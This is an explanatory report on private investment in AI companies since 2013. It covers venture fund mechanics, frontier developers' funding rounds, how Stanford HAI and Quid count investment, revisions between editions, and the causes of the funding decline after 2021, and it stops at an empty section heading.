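# Private investment in AI since 2013 and the decline in funding after 2021

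## Who funds AI companies, and in what forms

Private investment in artificial intelligence is the money that investors put into AI companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In 2025 it came to $344.7 billion worldwide, more than double the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field. By the same measure, annual investment had reached about $145 billion in 2021, then fallen for two years to about $104 billion in 2023. During that decline, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, in late 2022, and GPT-4, the most capable language model of its day, in early 2023. Explaining why investment fell during such progress requires knowing who the investors are, what they buy and when they get their money back.

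### How a venture fund works

Young technology companies have traditionally raised outside money from venture capital funds, which invest in private companies in return for shares. NVCA (2026), the American industry's trade association, describes a fund structure that has hardly changed in decades. A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, usually ten years. The venture firm, as general partner, chooses the companies and manages the holdings. The limited partners are pension funds, university endowments and other institutions that supply the capital and take no part in day-to-day decisions. They are called "limited" because their liability for the fund's debts stops at the amount they have paid in or promised, according to the glossary of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024).

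A limited partner that commits $10 million to a fund pays it in installments. The general partner calls for the money as it finds companies to buy into, typically over three to five years. It might call for $500,000 in one quarter for a first investment, then $1.2 million two quarters later for a second purchase of shares. A limited partner that misses a call can forfeit its existing stake in the fund. Because of this schedule, some of the money that reaches companies in a given year comes from commitments that institutions made several years earlier, when the outlook may have been quite different.

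The general partner usually charges 2 percent of the committed capital each year, which is $20 million for a $1 billion fund, whatever the fund's results. It also keeps about 20 percent of the profits above an agreed threshold. The limited partners receive the rest, but only once the fund has sold its holdings. A fund shows losses for roughly its first four years, because fees and early failures come before any successes. Returns tend to turn positive between years five and eight. Funds often outlast their planned ten-year life. Adam Grosher of the J. Paul Getty Trust, a limited partner that NVCA quotes, described funds 15, 18 and even 20 years old that still held good companies.

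Institutions accept the wait because one success can cover the losses from many failures. In 1957 an early venture firm, the American Research and Development Corporation, invested $70,000 in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and over fourteen years the stake returned about $355 million. Institutions also rely on exits from old funds to supply the cash for new funds' capital calls. When exits are scarce, limited partners pay in more than they get back and have less to promise to the next fund.

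### Rounds, stages and valuations

A private company raises money by selling new shares in funding rounds, which investors classify by stage. A seed round pays for a first product. Early-stage rounds, mostly called Series A and Series B, pay for turning the product into a business, and late-stage rounds, from Series C onward, pay for expansion. These labels are applied loosely, and some companies now raise seed rounds larger than a typical Series C.

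Every round needs a price. Suppose a company has 40 million shares, and its founders and a group of investors agree on $10 a share. The company is then worth $400 million before the new money arrives, which is its pre-money valuation. The investors pay $100 million for 10 million newly issued shares. The company now has 50 million shares and a post-money valuation of $500 million, and the new investors own

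$100 million ÷ ($400 million + $100 million) = 20 percent.

A founder who held half the company before the funding round holds 40 percent after it, a reduction investors call dilution. If the next round prices the shares at $20, up from $10, everyone's holding has doubled in value on paper, though no shareholder has received any cash.

Companies raise much more money in later rounds but usually sell a smaller stake. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), a quarterly survey of the venture market, gives worldwide medians for that quarter. The last column below divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to the stake a typical company sells.

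| Round | Median amount raised | Median pre-money valuation | Approximate share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $3.0 million | $15.5 million | 16% |
| Series A | $14.3 million | $56.6 million | 20% |
| Series B | $28.6 million | $179.5 million | 14% |
| Series C | $57.6 million | $480 million | 11% |
| Series D and later | $143 million | $1.79 billion | 7% |

The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general AI models, raise money in the same way but in much larger amounts. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, or about 14 percent of the company. That round was about 850 times the median for Series D and later. Two months later Anthropic (2026) announced a round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, or just under 7 percent of the company.

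Both the valuation and the size of a round can be misleading. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack, most importantly the right to get their money back first. If the company in the example above later sold for only $150 million, the new investors, who own just a fifth of the shares, would take their $100 million and leave $50 million for everyone else. Yet a post-money valuation prices every share as if it were one of the newest and best protected. The economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, whom NVCA cites, found that such valuations overstate fair value by roughly 50 percent.

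Investors do not always pay in full at the start. Of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to put into OpenAI's round, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed.

### Exits

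An exit is a sale of the company or a stock market listing, through which early investors get their money back. Sales are far more common. Among venture-backed companies in the United States in 2025, NVCA counts 1,029 acquisitions by other companies, 315 buyouts by private equity firms and 66 listings. But the listings were worth $105 billion, about as much as all the acquisitions and buyouts with a known price combined, so a fund's results can depend on one or two listings.

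Investors and employees can also sell their shares to someone else while the company stays private. These secondary sales came to about $106 billion in 2025. OpenAI arranged one for $6.6 billion of its shares at a $500 billion valuation. The cash goes to the sellers, so the company has no more to spend on research.

A listing can both raise money for a company and let existing shareholders sell. Anthropic priced its listing on November 18, 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold 956 million of them and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million, so about $79 billion went to Anthropic and $2 billion to earlier investors and other holders. The total of $81.3 billion was a record, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX had raised in June, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.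 The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Most of its early backers benefit mainly from having a public market in which to sell later. Any money Anthropic raises after the listing no longer counts as private investment.

### Investors other than venture funds

Venture funds could not have paid for rounds of this size by themselves. The investors in Anthropic's $65 billion round are a fair sample of who takes part. They include old venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed; growth funds, which buy into companies that already have large sales and need money to expand; hedge funds such as Coatue and D1; and managers of ordinary savings such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. The last two types are called crossover investors because they hold both listed and private shares. They can always buy listed shares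 instead, so what they will pay for private ones depends heavily on stock market prices.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, now regularly invest in the largest rounds. Singapore's GIC and Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX have all bought into Anthropic. NVCA estimates that such funds joined seven of the ten largest American venture deals of 2025 and together put in about $25 billion.

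Technology companies also invest, using their own profits or borrowing. In OpenAI's $122 billion round, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, for a total of $110 billion. Across the whole American venture market in 2025, NVCA attributes 57.7 percent of deal value to corporate investors. That figure probably overstates their share. KPMG, which uses the same database, says its own corporate totals count the full value of every round a corporate investor joined, including other investors' contributions. Some of these companies also sell chips or computing power to the developers they invest in, so part of the money comes back to them as orders.

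Individuals play a small part. Wealthy people known as angel investors often supply a start-up's first money, and OpenAI raised over $3 billion of its 2026 round from individuals through banks.

Unlike these investors, lenders want repayment with interest and no share of the company, so they are wary of businesses that lose money. When OpenAI closed its round, it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks, less than 4 percent of what it had just raised from shareholders. A convertible note starts as debt and turns into shares later, often at the next round. Anthropic, which had issued such notes, reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, even though its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, traced most of the loss to a rise in the value of the notes.

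### What private funding leaves out

Google DeepMind is also a frontier developer, but it has no funding rounds. Its owner Alphabet, Google's parent company, funds it from advertising and other revenue, so totals for private AI investment exclude its budget. These totals also exclude what the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, spend on their own data centers and chips. Stanford HAI tracks that capital expenditure separately and finds that it has more than doubled since ChatGPT's release.

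If Amazon uses its profits to buy shares in Anthropic, the purchase counts as private investment. Profits it spends on building a data center to rent to Anthropic do not count, even though each dollar may do as much for Anthropic's next model as a dollar spent on shares.

Companies can also move from one form of funding to another. In early 2026 the AI developer xAI raised $20 billion from private investors, and in the same quarter SpaceX bought it for $250 billion. xAI could then draw on the budget of a much larger company, which went public in June. A fall in private investment can therefore mean that AI developers are receiving less money, or only that they are getting it from other sources.

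### Why frontier developers need so much outside money

A developer pays for a new model long before the model earns anything. The developer needs computing power for the training run and the experiments that precede it, and researchers to design them. Once the model is on sale, every answer also takes computing power, so more users raise costs as well as revenue.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Its largest expense was computing, mostly rented cloud capacity. Stanford HAI, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts this expense at $16.3 billion, up from $5.8 billion in 2024 and split almost evenly between research and serving customers. The gap between spending and revenue has since widened. The Information's *OpenAI Expects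 Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Together, those two years would use $85 billion of the $122 billion round. The remaining $37 billion is barely more than the $35 billion that Amazon has promised conditionally, though OpenAI also had cash from earlier rounds.

Anthropic's sales covered only about two thirds of its computing costs in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Tully reports, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Dina (2026), in a later comparison titled *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites Financial Times figures that still show Anthropic making an operating loss, of $567 million for a quarter, compared with $13.5 billion at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files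 Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

So Anthropic's future bills explain its return to investors better than its past losses do. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity and equipment, and Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that whether or not it uses what it has reserved. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. These commitments are far larger than its revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic had to make them before it could know what its future models would earn. A supplier that builds data centers based on such a contract needs some assurance that the customer can pay, and a large reserve of investors' money helps provide it.

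## How private AI investment is counted

The $344.7 billion figure for 2025 comes from Quid, a data company that supplies the AI Index's investment statistics. No public register records every private deal, so Quid works from commercial databases and uses a text search to identify the AI companies in them. Both steps produce errors, some large enough to change how deep the fall in funding after 2021 looks.

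### How Quid builds the series

According to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025), Quid starts with profiles of more than 8 million public and private companies. Most of the deal records come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Quid fills gaps with records from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. It then searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It keeps matching companies that have received more than $1.5 million over roughly the past decade and sorts their deals by year and type. The figures for generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, come from a separate search for "generative AI" and two variants of the phrase.

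Sources word the $1.5 million threshold differently. Stanford HAI applies it to a company's funding since 2013. The research website Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, defines private investment in the notes to *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) as investment of more than $1.5 million, which could mean a single deal. If a start-up raised $1 million in 2014 and $5 million in 2016, both rounds would count under Stanford HAI's wording, but a threshold for single deals would exclude the first. The difference to the total is probably small. The threshold is also not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), so slightly smaller companies qualify now than in 2013.

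If the search returns more than 7,000 companies, an algorithm keeps the 7,000 whose text looks most relevant. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, about 7,500 companies qualified and Quid kept 7,000. But the report also shows more than 9,200 newly funded AI companies in 15 countries over the same ten years. Either the report counted some companies in more than one year or the limit did not apply to every figure.

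Many companies announce a funding round without disclosing the amount. Quid counts these rounds as deals, but they add nothing to the total. The average deal size that Stanford HAI publishes for 2025 confirms this, because it works out only if one leaves out the 324 undisclosed deals:

$344.66 billion ÷ (5,505 − 324) = $66.5 million.

Counting deals with undisclosed amounts can distort a trend. In Kariuki's figures, the total number of deals fell from 3,977 in 2023 to 3,526 in 2024. The entire drop came from deals with no disclosed amount, which fell from 680 to 207. Deals with a known amount rose slightly, from 3,297 to 3,319.

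### The private series and the corporate series

Quid defines a private investment as a sale of newly issued shares or debt to selected investors, so the money goes to the company. Quid records a purchase of existing ownership as a minority stake if the purchase is under 50 percent and as a merger or acquisition if it is over 50 percent. By these definitions, OpenAI's $6.6 billion secondary sale does not belong in the private investment series. Excluding such sales makes the series more useful for judging how much companies have to spend.

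The corporate series adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings to private investment. For 2025 it came to $581.7 billion, of which acquisitions made up $214.4 billion. A few takeovers can make up much of a year's acquisitions. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI lists the purchases of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, for $19.8 billion and of Citrix, a business software company, for $17.2 billion. Together these made up 44 percent of the AI acquisitions it recorded for 2022, and the money went to the companies' former shareholders. Our World in Data describes the series as covering privately held companies, but both companies were publicly traded when they were bought.

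The size and length of the decline after 2021 depend on whether one counts corporate or private investment. According to Stanford HAI's latest figures, corporate investment fell by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023, while private investment fell by 28 percent. Most of the difference comes from acquisitions, which fell by more than half. Private investment passed its 2021 level in 2024, a year before corporate investment did.

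### What passes for an AI company

A search for "AI" on a website finds companies that use the technology, or say they do, as well as companies that develop it. A $2.54 billion round by GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, tops the 2023 edition's list of private AI investments for 2022. GAC Aion raised $1.11 billion in another round, and Hozon, another electric car maker, raised about $760 million in two rounds. Together the two companies received $4.4 billion, a third of the private AI investment that Stanford HAI recorded for China that year. Car makers use machine learning for driver assistance and other purposes, but much of this money presumably paid for factories and cars.

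The American list is similar. Faire, an online wholesale marketplace, ranks second with $820 million, and Anthropic ranks third with $580 million, or 0.6 percent of the world total. The largest categories of AI investment in 2022 were medicine and healthcare ($6.1 billion), data management and cloud services ($5.9 billion) and financial technology ($5.5 billion). Because the "AI" label covers so many kinds of business, total investment can fall sharply without any change in what frontier developers receive.

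Some entries look like mistakes. The same world list includes $2.15 billion for Idience, a South Korean drug developer, and $1.5 billion for Uali, an Argentine drone company. The chapter's summary leaves out these two and lists GAC Aion, the weapons maker Anduril and the software company Celonis as the three largest deals. The doubtful amounts still seem to be in the country totals. Uali's round makes up nearly all of Argentina's $1.52 billion, which placed the country tenth in the world, ahead of Japan and Switzerland. If both amounts are wrong, they inflated the 2022 total by up to $3.65 billion, or 4 percent. Errors of this size make the ranking of smaller countries unreliable, though they are too small to change the worldwide trend.

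### Why the figures for past years change

In each edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI adds a new year of figures and can revise those for earlier years. It has raised the figures for 2021 and 2022 considerably since it first published them.

| Edition of the AI Index | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $93.5 billion | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $125.4 billion | $91.9 billion | – | −26.7% |
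| 2024 | $132.4 billion | $103.4 billion | $96.0 billion | −21.9% |
| 2025 | $145.4 billion | $113.0 billion | $104.3 billion | −22.3% |
| 2026 | $145.4 billion | $113.0 billion | $104.3 billion | −22.3% |

Comparing figures from different editions can give a badly wrong answer. Investment appears to fall by less than 2 percent from 2021 to 2022 if the 2021 figure comes from the 2022 edition and the 2022 figure comes from the 2023 edition. Within the 2023 edition, the fall was 26.7 percent. Later revisions made the fall smaller because Quid raised its first figure for 2022 by 23 percent but raised the 2023 edition's figure for 2021 by only 16 percent. Every edition that covers both years shows a drop of more than a fifth.

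Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) repeats the usual explanation for the revisions, which is that Quid keeps adding companies to its database. Some of the late additions were large deals. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the number of 2022 deals worth $100 million to $500 million rose from 164 to 187. The growth rates that Kariuki gives imply about $61 billion of investment in the United States in 2022, up from $47.4 billion in the 2023 edition. This increase accounts for about two thirds of all the investment Quid had added for the year.

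Relabeling may also explain some of the increase in the figures for 2021. Once Quid labels a company as an AI company, it also counts the company's earlier deals. The series could therefore include the 2021 funding round of a software business that put "AI" on its website in 2023, even if the business had nothing to do with AI in 2021. Stanford HAI had a similar problem with American government grants, because agencies were adding AI work to awards they had made years before. HAI now counts only the payments that follow an award's first mention of AI. Quid's published method has no such step for companies, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the increase comes from relabeling.

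Counts of newly funded AI companies have also changed between editions, sometimes downward. The 2023 edition reported 1,392 for 2022. The growth rate in the 2024 edition implies about 1,290, and a chart from the 2025 edition, reprinted in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), shows 1,601. The count for generative AI varies more. Stanford HAI first counted 99 newly funded generative AI companies for 2023, and a year later Kariuki gave 179 for the same year.

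Totals for all AI investment have recently changed little between editions. The 2026 edition left the totals for 2021, 2022 and 2023 unchanged and raised the 2024 total by less than half a percent. The 2025 total has not yet been revised.

### How other providers count

Other data providers use different rules for which companies count as AI companies and which deals count as venture funding. Crunchbase tags companies by industry. Its venture totals include seed, angel and venture rounds, and private equity rounds in companies that had already raised venture capital. PitchBook, whose database NVCA and KPMG use, has analysts assign companies to a category for AI and machine learning. CB Insights, a market research company, leaves out loans and money that depends on future milestones. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, takes its deals from the database Preqin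 and combines Preqin's categories with its own keyword search.

The 2025 total depends heavily on these choices. HumanX's *AI companies collectively pulled in $211 billion in 2025* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data, gives a total about $134 billion below Quid's $344.7 billion. Quid uses Crunchbase only to fill gaps in Capital IQ. Its figure also includes debt, and its text search probably captures more companies. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

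Estimates of AI's share of all venture funding differ just as widely. For 2025, the consulting firm Bain put the share at over a quarter and CB Insights at about half. Most of that gap probably comes from how each firm defines an AI company, since disagreement over how much money start-ups raised could hardly produce such a large difference. One firm may count an accounting software company as an AI company once it adds an AI assistant to its product, while another may not. As more companies add such features, AI's share will rise under a loose definition even if investors keep backing the same kinds of business.

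Providers also report different totals for venture funding of all kinds, which don't depend on how they define AI. For the first quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $300 billion worldwide and KPMG counted $330.9 billion. The treatment of a single deal can produce a difference this large. OpenAI's $122 billion round in March included a conditional $35 billion from Amazon. Leaving out that $35 billion would lower a provider's total by more than the gap between Crunchbase and KPMG. Dating the round to April would move more than a third of the quarter's funding into the next quarter.

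### Money outside the totals

Private investment figures leave out spending by listed companies such as Alphabet and much of the money that comes from governments. The missing government money matters most for China. In 2025, American companies received $285.9 billion in private investment, 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese companies. But the Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which aim to earn a return and advance official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The AI portion is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid records for China from 2013 to 2025.

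The two Chinese figures cannot simply be added together, because they cover different periods and may overlap, since Quid's underlying data includes stakes that governments buy. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion comes to less than $8 billion a year. Actual spending was surely uneven, but state money on that scale would narrow the recent gap with the United States and would not come close to closing it. More state money may follow, because in March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

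Governments also pay for AI through contracts and research grants. Stanford HAI tracks these separately for the United States and Europe, and checks them more carefully than Quid seems to check companies. After a keyword search, a language model scores how relevant each award is to AI. Researchers then read the low-scoring awards and all the high-value contracts. A similar check on the largest private deals would at least have flagged GAC Aion. But the government data is also incomplete. In the 2022 fiscal year, 49 American agencies failed to report more than $5 billion in spending to the federal database that Stanford HAI uses for grants.

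Stanford HAI publishes its figures in current dollars, whereas Our World in Data's *Global total private investment in AI* (2025) adjusts them for inflation, converting them to 2021 dollars using American consumer prices. Those prices rose by about 12 percent between 2021 and 2023, so the 28 percent fall in private investment was about 36 percent after inflation. Prices had risen by about 16 percent by 2024, so that year's $151.5 billion was worth about $131 billion in 2021 dollars, still below the 2021 peak. Investment easily passed that peak in 2025, even after inflation.

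Our World in Data adjusts AI investment for inflation using consumer prices, although AI companies spend their money on chips, computing time and researchers. It uses consumer prices because no price index exists for what these companies buy. The adjusted figures compare AI investment with what else the money could have bought. They don't measure how much computing it paid for, and the price of some crucial AI technology has fallen rapidly.

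### Which series to use

The AI Index's private series is good for comparing how much money investors put into private AI companies from one year to the next, provided that all the figures come from one edition. It goes back to 2013 and has kept roughly the same search terms. Small changes deserve little weight, because Quid raised its total for 2023 by almost 9 percent within a year of publishing it. The corporate series is better suited to questions about takeovers and who owns AI companies.

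Neither series can show whether a fall in funding has anything to do with AI. Our World in Data notes that interest rates, investors' mood and a single very large deal can all move the totals. Comparing AI funding with all venture funding can show whether a fall is part of a wider slump. Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights each make this comparison possible, and both totals should come from the same provider because different providers use different counting rules.

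None of these databases has a category that matches the frontier developers. "Generative AI" comes closest, but it also covers hundreds of companies that build products on other developers' models. Because there are so few frontier developers, adding up their announced funding rounds gives a better estimate. Estimating all the money behind frontier AI also requires including the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, while counting only once the money that developers raise from investors and then pay to cloud companies.

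## Growth to the 2021 peak and decline to 2023

Private investment in AI companies rose from about $5 billion in 2013 to $145 billion in 2021, then fell by 22 percent in 2022 and another 8 percent in 2023. In the table below, the figures from 2017 onward come from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, and those for 2015 and 2016 come from its 2023 edition. The 2013 figure is calculated from the 2023 edition's statement that investment in 2022 was 18 times as high. Stanford HAI's charts have no figure for 2014. Stanford HAI has not since revised its totals for corporate investment in those early years, so the private figures are probably still right. The last column converts each amount to 2021 dollars using American consumer prices, as Our World in Data does in *Private investment in AI by region* (2026).

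| Year | Private AI investment | Change on previous year | In 2021 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $5 billion | – | $6 billion |
| 2014 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | $13.4 billion | – | $15 billion |
| 2016 | $17.1 billion | +28% | $19 billion |
| 2017 | $25.7 billion | +50% | $28 billion |
| 2018 | $43.1 billion | +68% | $47 billion |
| 2019 | $58.2 billion | +35% | $62 billion |
| 2020 | $73.8 billion | +27% | $77 billion |
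| 2021 | $145.4 billion | +97% | $145 billion |
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | −22% | $105 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | −8% | $93 billion |

Private investment in AI grew far more in 2021 than in any other year in this period. Investors put in $71.6 billion more than in 2020, an increase almost as large as 2020's total.

Funding rounds became more numerous and larger between 2013 and 2021. The 2023 edition counts roughly 600 rounds in 2013 and 4,020 in 2021, and the average round grew from about $9 million to $31 million.

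Some of this growth came from a larger venture market, but most of it came from a shift toward AI within that market. AI start-ups received about 3 percent of the world's venture capital in 2012, 15 percent in 2016 and over 21 percent in 2020, according to ITIF (2022), an American think tank citing an OECD study. AI venture funding rose from under $3 billion to almost $75 billion over the same period. These figures imply that the whole venture market grew to between three and four times its 2012 size, while AI's share grew sevenfold.

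### What investors paid for before 2021

Self-driving cars received more than any other field. Their share of investment in AI start-ups was less than 5 percent until 2015, then rose to 23 percent in 2017 and 30 percent by mid-2018, according to MLex's *AI investment increasingly going to self-driving vehicle startups, OECD report says* (2019). *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, which reports an OECD analysis of 20,549 deals in 8,300 AI firms, found that companies working on driverless vehicles and related mobility technologies raised $95 billion between 2012 and 2020. American and Chinese companies received 98 percent of that.

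Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) also ranks self-driving first, but with a much smaller amount of $7.7 billion between January 2018 and October 2019, or 9.9 percent of the total. The OECD uses a wider category, which covers "related mobility technologies" and may well include ride-hailing companies. Self-driving was almost certainly the largest field, but its share could have been anywhere from a tenth to a third.

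Facial recognition raised $4.7 billion in the same 22 months, as much as drug discovery and cancer treatment. Much of the interest in it came from China, where 8.8 percent of the AI start-ups that raised money in the year to July 2019 worked on it. In that year, 486 Chinese start-ups raised $16.6 billion, an average of $34.1 million each, which was three times the American average of $11.3 million. Stanford HAI attributes China's strong funding in 2018 to a handful of companies that raised exceptionally large sums. OECD data shows that investment in China spiked in 2017 and 2018 and slumped in 2019, two years before the worldwide peak.

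Venture investment in AI for healthcare and biotechnology grew later, from under $1 billion in 2014 to almost $12 billion in 2020, according to the OECD's *AI growth and governance* (2021). It doubled in 2020, at least partly because of the pandemic. Companies selling AI for business processes and support services also received a large and steady share of AI venture funding, including 11 percent in 2020. The fastest-growing field in Stanford HAI's 2019 data was robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office work such as copying data between systems. It raised over $1 billion in 2018.

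Very little of this investment paid for the kind of work that frontier developers now do, so investors who lost confidence in AI in 2021 would mostly have been doubting driverless cars, medical software and sales tools. The OECD's data places companies that train general models in a category called IT infrastructure and hosting, along with data storage and cloud companies. Between 2012 and 2020, that category received 10 percent of AI venture funding in the United States and 8 percent in China, while mobility received 30 percent and 41 percent respectively. In Europe, the largest shares went to media and marketing (20 percent) and business services (19 percent).

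### Who paid

American investors supplied 43 percent of AI venture funding in 2020, Chinese investors 20 percent and EU investors 9 percent, according to *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*. These shares are approximate because the OECD had no record of what each investor paid in rounds with investors from several countries, and split the amount equally.

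American companies received 57 percent of the money that year and Chinese companies 24 percent. Both countries drew in more than their own investors paid out worldwide, with the difference coming from Europe, Japan and the rest of the world. American and Chinese investors had also begun to withdraw from each other's markets. By 2020 Chinese investors provided only 3 percent of AI venture funding in the United States, and American investors 10 percent in China.

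The best-known foreign investor was the Vision Fund, which Japan's SoftBank opened in 2017 with nearly $100 billion, most of it from state funds in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. The fund was larger than all the private AI investment Quid records from 2013 to 2017. Much of its money went into companies with only a loose connection to AI, such as ride-hailing and office rental businesses. The OECD sorts investors by country, not by name, so its data doesn't show how much of the AI boom the Vision Fund paid for.

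### The missing large rounds

The fall in 2022 can be split into a fall in the number of rounds and a fall in their average size. Both figures have to come from one edition, and the 2023 edition is the one that gives round counts for 2021 and 2022 side by side. (It puts the fall at 26.7 percent, against 22 percent in the latest edition.) The number of rounds fell from 4,020 to 3,538, or 12 percent, and the average round shrank from $31.2 million to $26.0 million, or 17 percent:

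(3,538 ÷ 4,020) × ($26.0 million ÷ $31.2 million) = 0.880 × 0.833 = 0.733.

The average size of funding rounds therefore mattered somewhat more than the number of rounds. These averages include rounds with no disclosed amount. Excluding them raises both averages by about $5 million but barely changes the relative contributions of size and number.

The next table breaks the rounds down by size. It gives two counts each for 2022 and 2023 because Quid added many rounds to both years after first publishing the counts. The counts come from Stanford HAI's 2023 and 2024 editions and Kariuki's 2025 edition.

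| Size of round | 2021 (2023 edition) | 2022 (2023 edition) | 2022 (2024 edition) | 2023 (2024 edition) | 2023 (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 13 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 277 | 164 | 187 | 120 | 134 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 277 | 238 | 260 | 182 | 200 |
| Under $50 million | 2,851 | 2,585 | 2,840 | 2,641 | 2,945 |
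| Undisclosed | 598 | 540 | 694 | 680 | 680 |
| Total | 4,020 | 3,538 | 3,994 | 3,639 | 3,977 |

The number of funding rounds of $100 million to $500 million fell by 41 percent in 2022, from 277 to 164, which probably accounts for most of that year's $33.5 billion decline in investment. At the minimum of $100 million each, the 113 fewer rounds would account for $11.3 billion of the decline. At a more plausible average of $200 million, they would account for two thirds of it. The number of rounds under $50 million fell by 9 percent.

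The number of rounds over $1 billion rose from four in 2021 to six, but two of the six are the doubtful entries for Idience of South Korea and Uali of Argentina. Without them, the count would be unchanged.

The 12 percent fall in the number of rounds may be overstated. Small deals often reach the databases late, so the newest year in any edition is the least complete. If we instead compare the second count that Quid published for each year, so that all the counts are the same age, the number of rounds barely falls, from 4,020 in 2021 to 3,994 in 2022 and 3,977 in 2023. This comparison is also biased, because Quid's coverage of companies widened over time. The true fall in the number of rounds in 2022 was probably between zero and 12 percent.

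The number of megarounds (rounds of $100 million or more) still nearly halved when compared at the same age, from 294 in 2021 to 200 in 2022 and 152 in 2023. Small start-ups, however, continued to raise money throughout the downturn.

In the 2024 edition's figures, the number of rounds fell by 9 percent in 2023, from 3,994 to 3,639, but the average size rose slightly, from $31.3 million to $32.4 million, excluding undisclosed rounds. Investors made fewer deals in every size class below $500 million and more in those above it. The number of newly funded companies rose by 41 percent to 1,812, even though total investment was still falling. In the 2023 edition's figures, that number had fallen the year before, from 1,669 to 1,392.

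### Which countries and fields lost money

American companies lost the most funding in 2022, but in 2023 they were the only large group whose funding grew. The table uses the same two editions of the AI Index. The figures for the earlier year in each pair are calculated from the growth rates Stanford HAI reports, and the last row is the world total minus the rows above it.

| Region | 2021 | 2022 | Change | 2022, revised | 2023 | Change |
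|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $73.4 billion | $47.4 billion | −35.5% | $55.1 billion | $67.2 billion | +22.1% |
| China | $22.8 billion | $13.4 billion | −41.3% | $13.9 billion | $7.8 billion | −44.2% |
| Rest of the world | $29.1 billion | $31.1 billion | +7% | $34.4 billion | $21.0 billion | −39% |

The United States and China account for all of the 2022 decline. Investment elsewhere rose slightly, but without the doubtful South Korean and Argentine deals it would have fallen by about 6 percent. The pattern reversed in 2023, when investment outside the United States fell by about 40 percent, though the European Union and the United Kingdom together had a smaller drop of 14 percent.

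China was the only country where private AI investment fell sharply in both 2022 and 2023. The two annual growth rates together imply a fall of about two thirds from 2021 to 2023, compared with about a fifth in the United States. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different editions, but the difference between the countries is far too large for revisions to explain. Founders raising money in late 2023 faced very different markets in the two countries, a difference that is not visible in the worldwide figure of −8 percent.

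The fields that had led the boom lost the most. Across 2018 and most of 2019, self-driving companies raised $7.7 billion and facial recognition companies raised $4.7 billion. In 2022 they raised $1.34 billion and $70 million, according to Stanford HAI's 2023 edition. The comparison is loose because Stanford HAI changed its categories in between and raised the minimum funding for inclusion from $400,000 to $1.5 million. Still, the figures imply that monthly funding for facial recognition fell by around 97 percent, and no plausible change of category would account for all of that.

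Health funding rose and fell with the pandemic. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a later analysis of more than 33,000 firms, shows it rising from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021, then falling to $12 billion in 2023. Investment in semiconductors, cybersecurity, industrial automation, drones and legal software rose in 2022, even though total AI investment fell by more than a fifth that year. China's largest gains may have been in semiconductors, where its companies raised $1.02 billion of the $1.65 billion raised worldwide.

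### Generative AI against everything else

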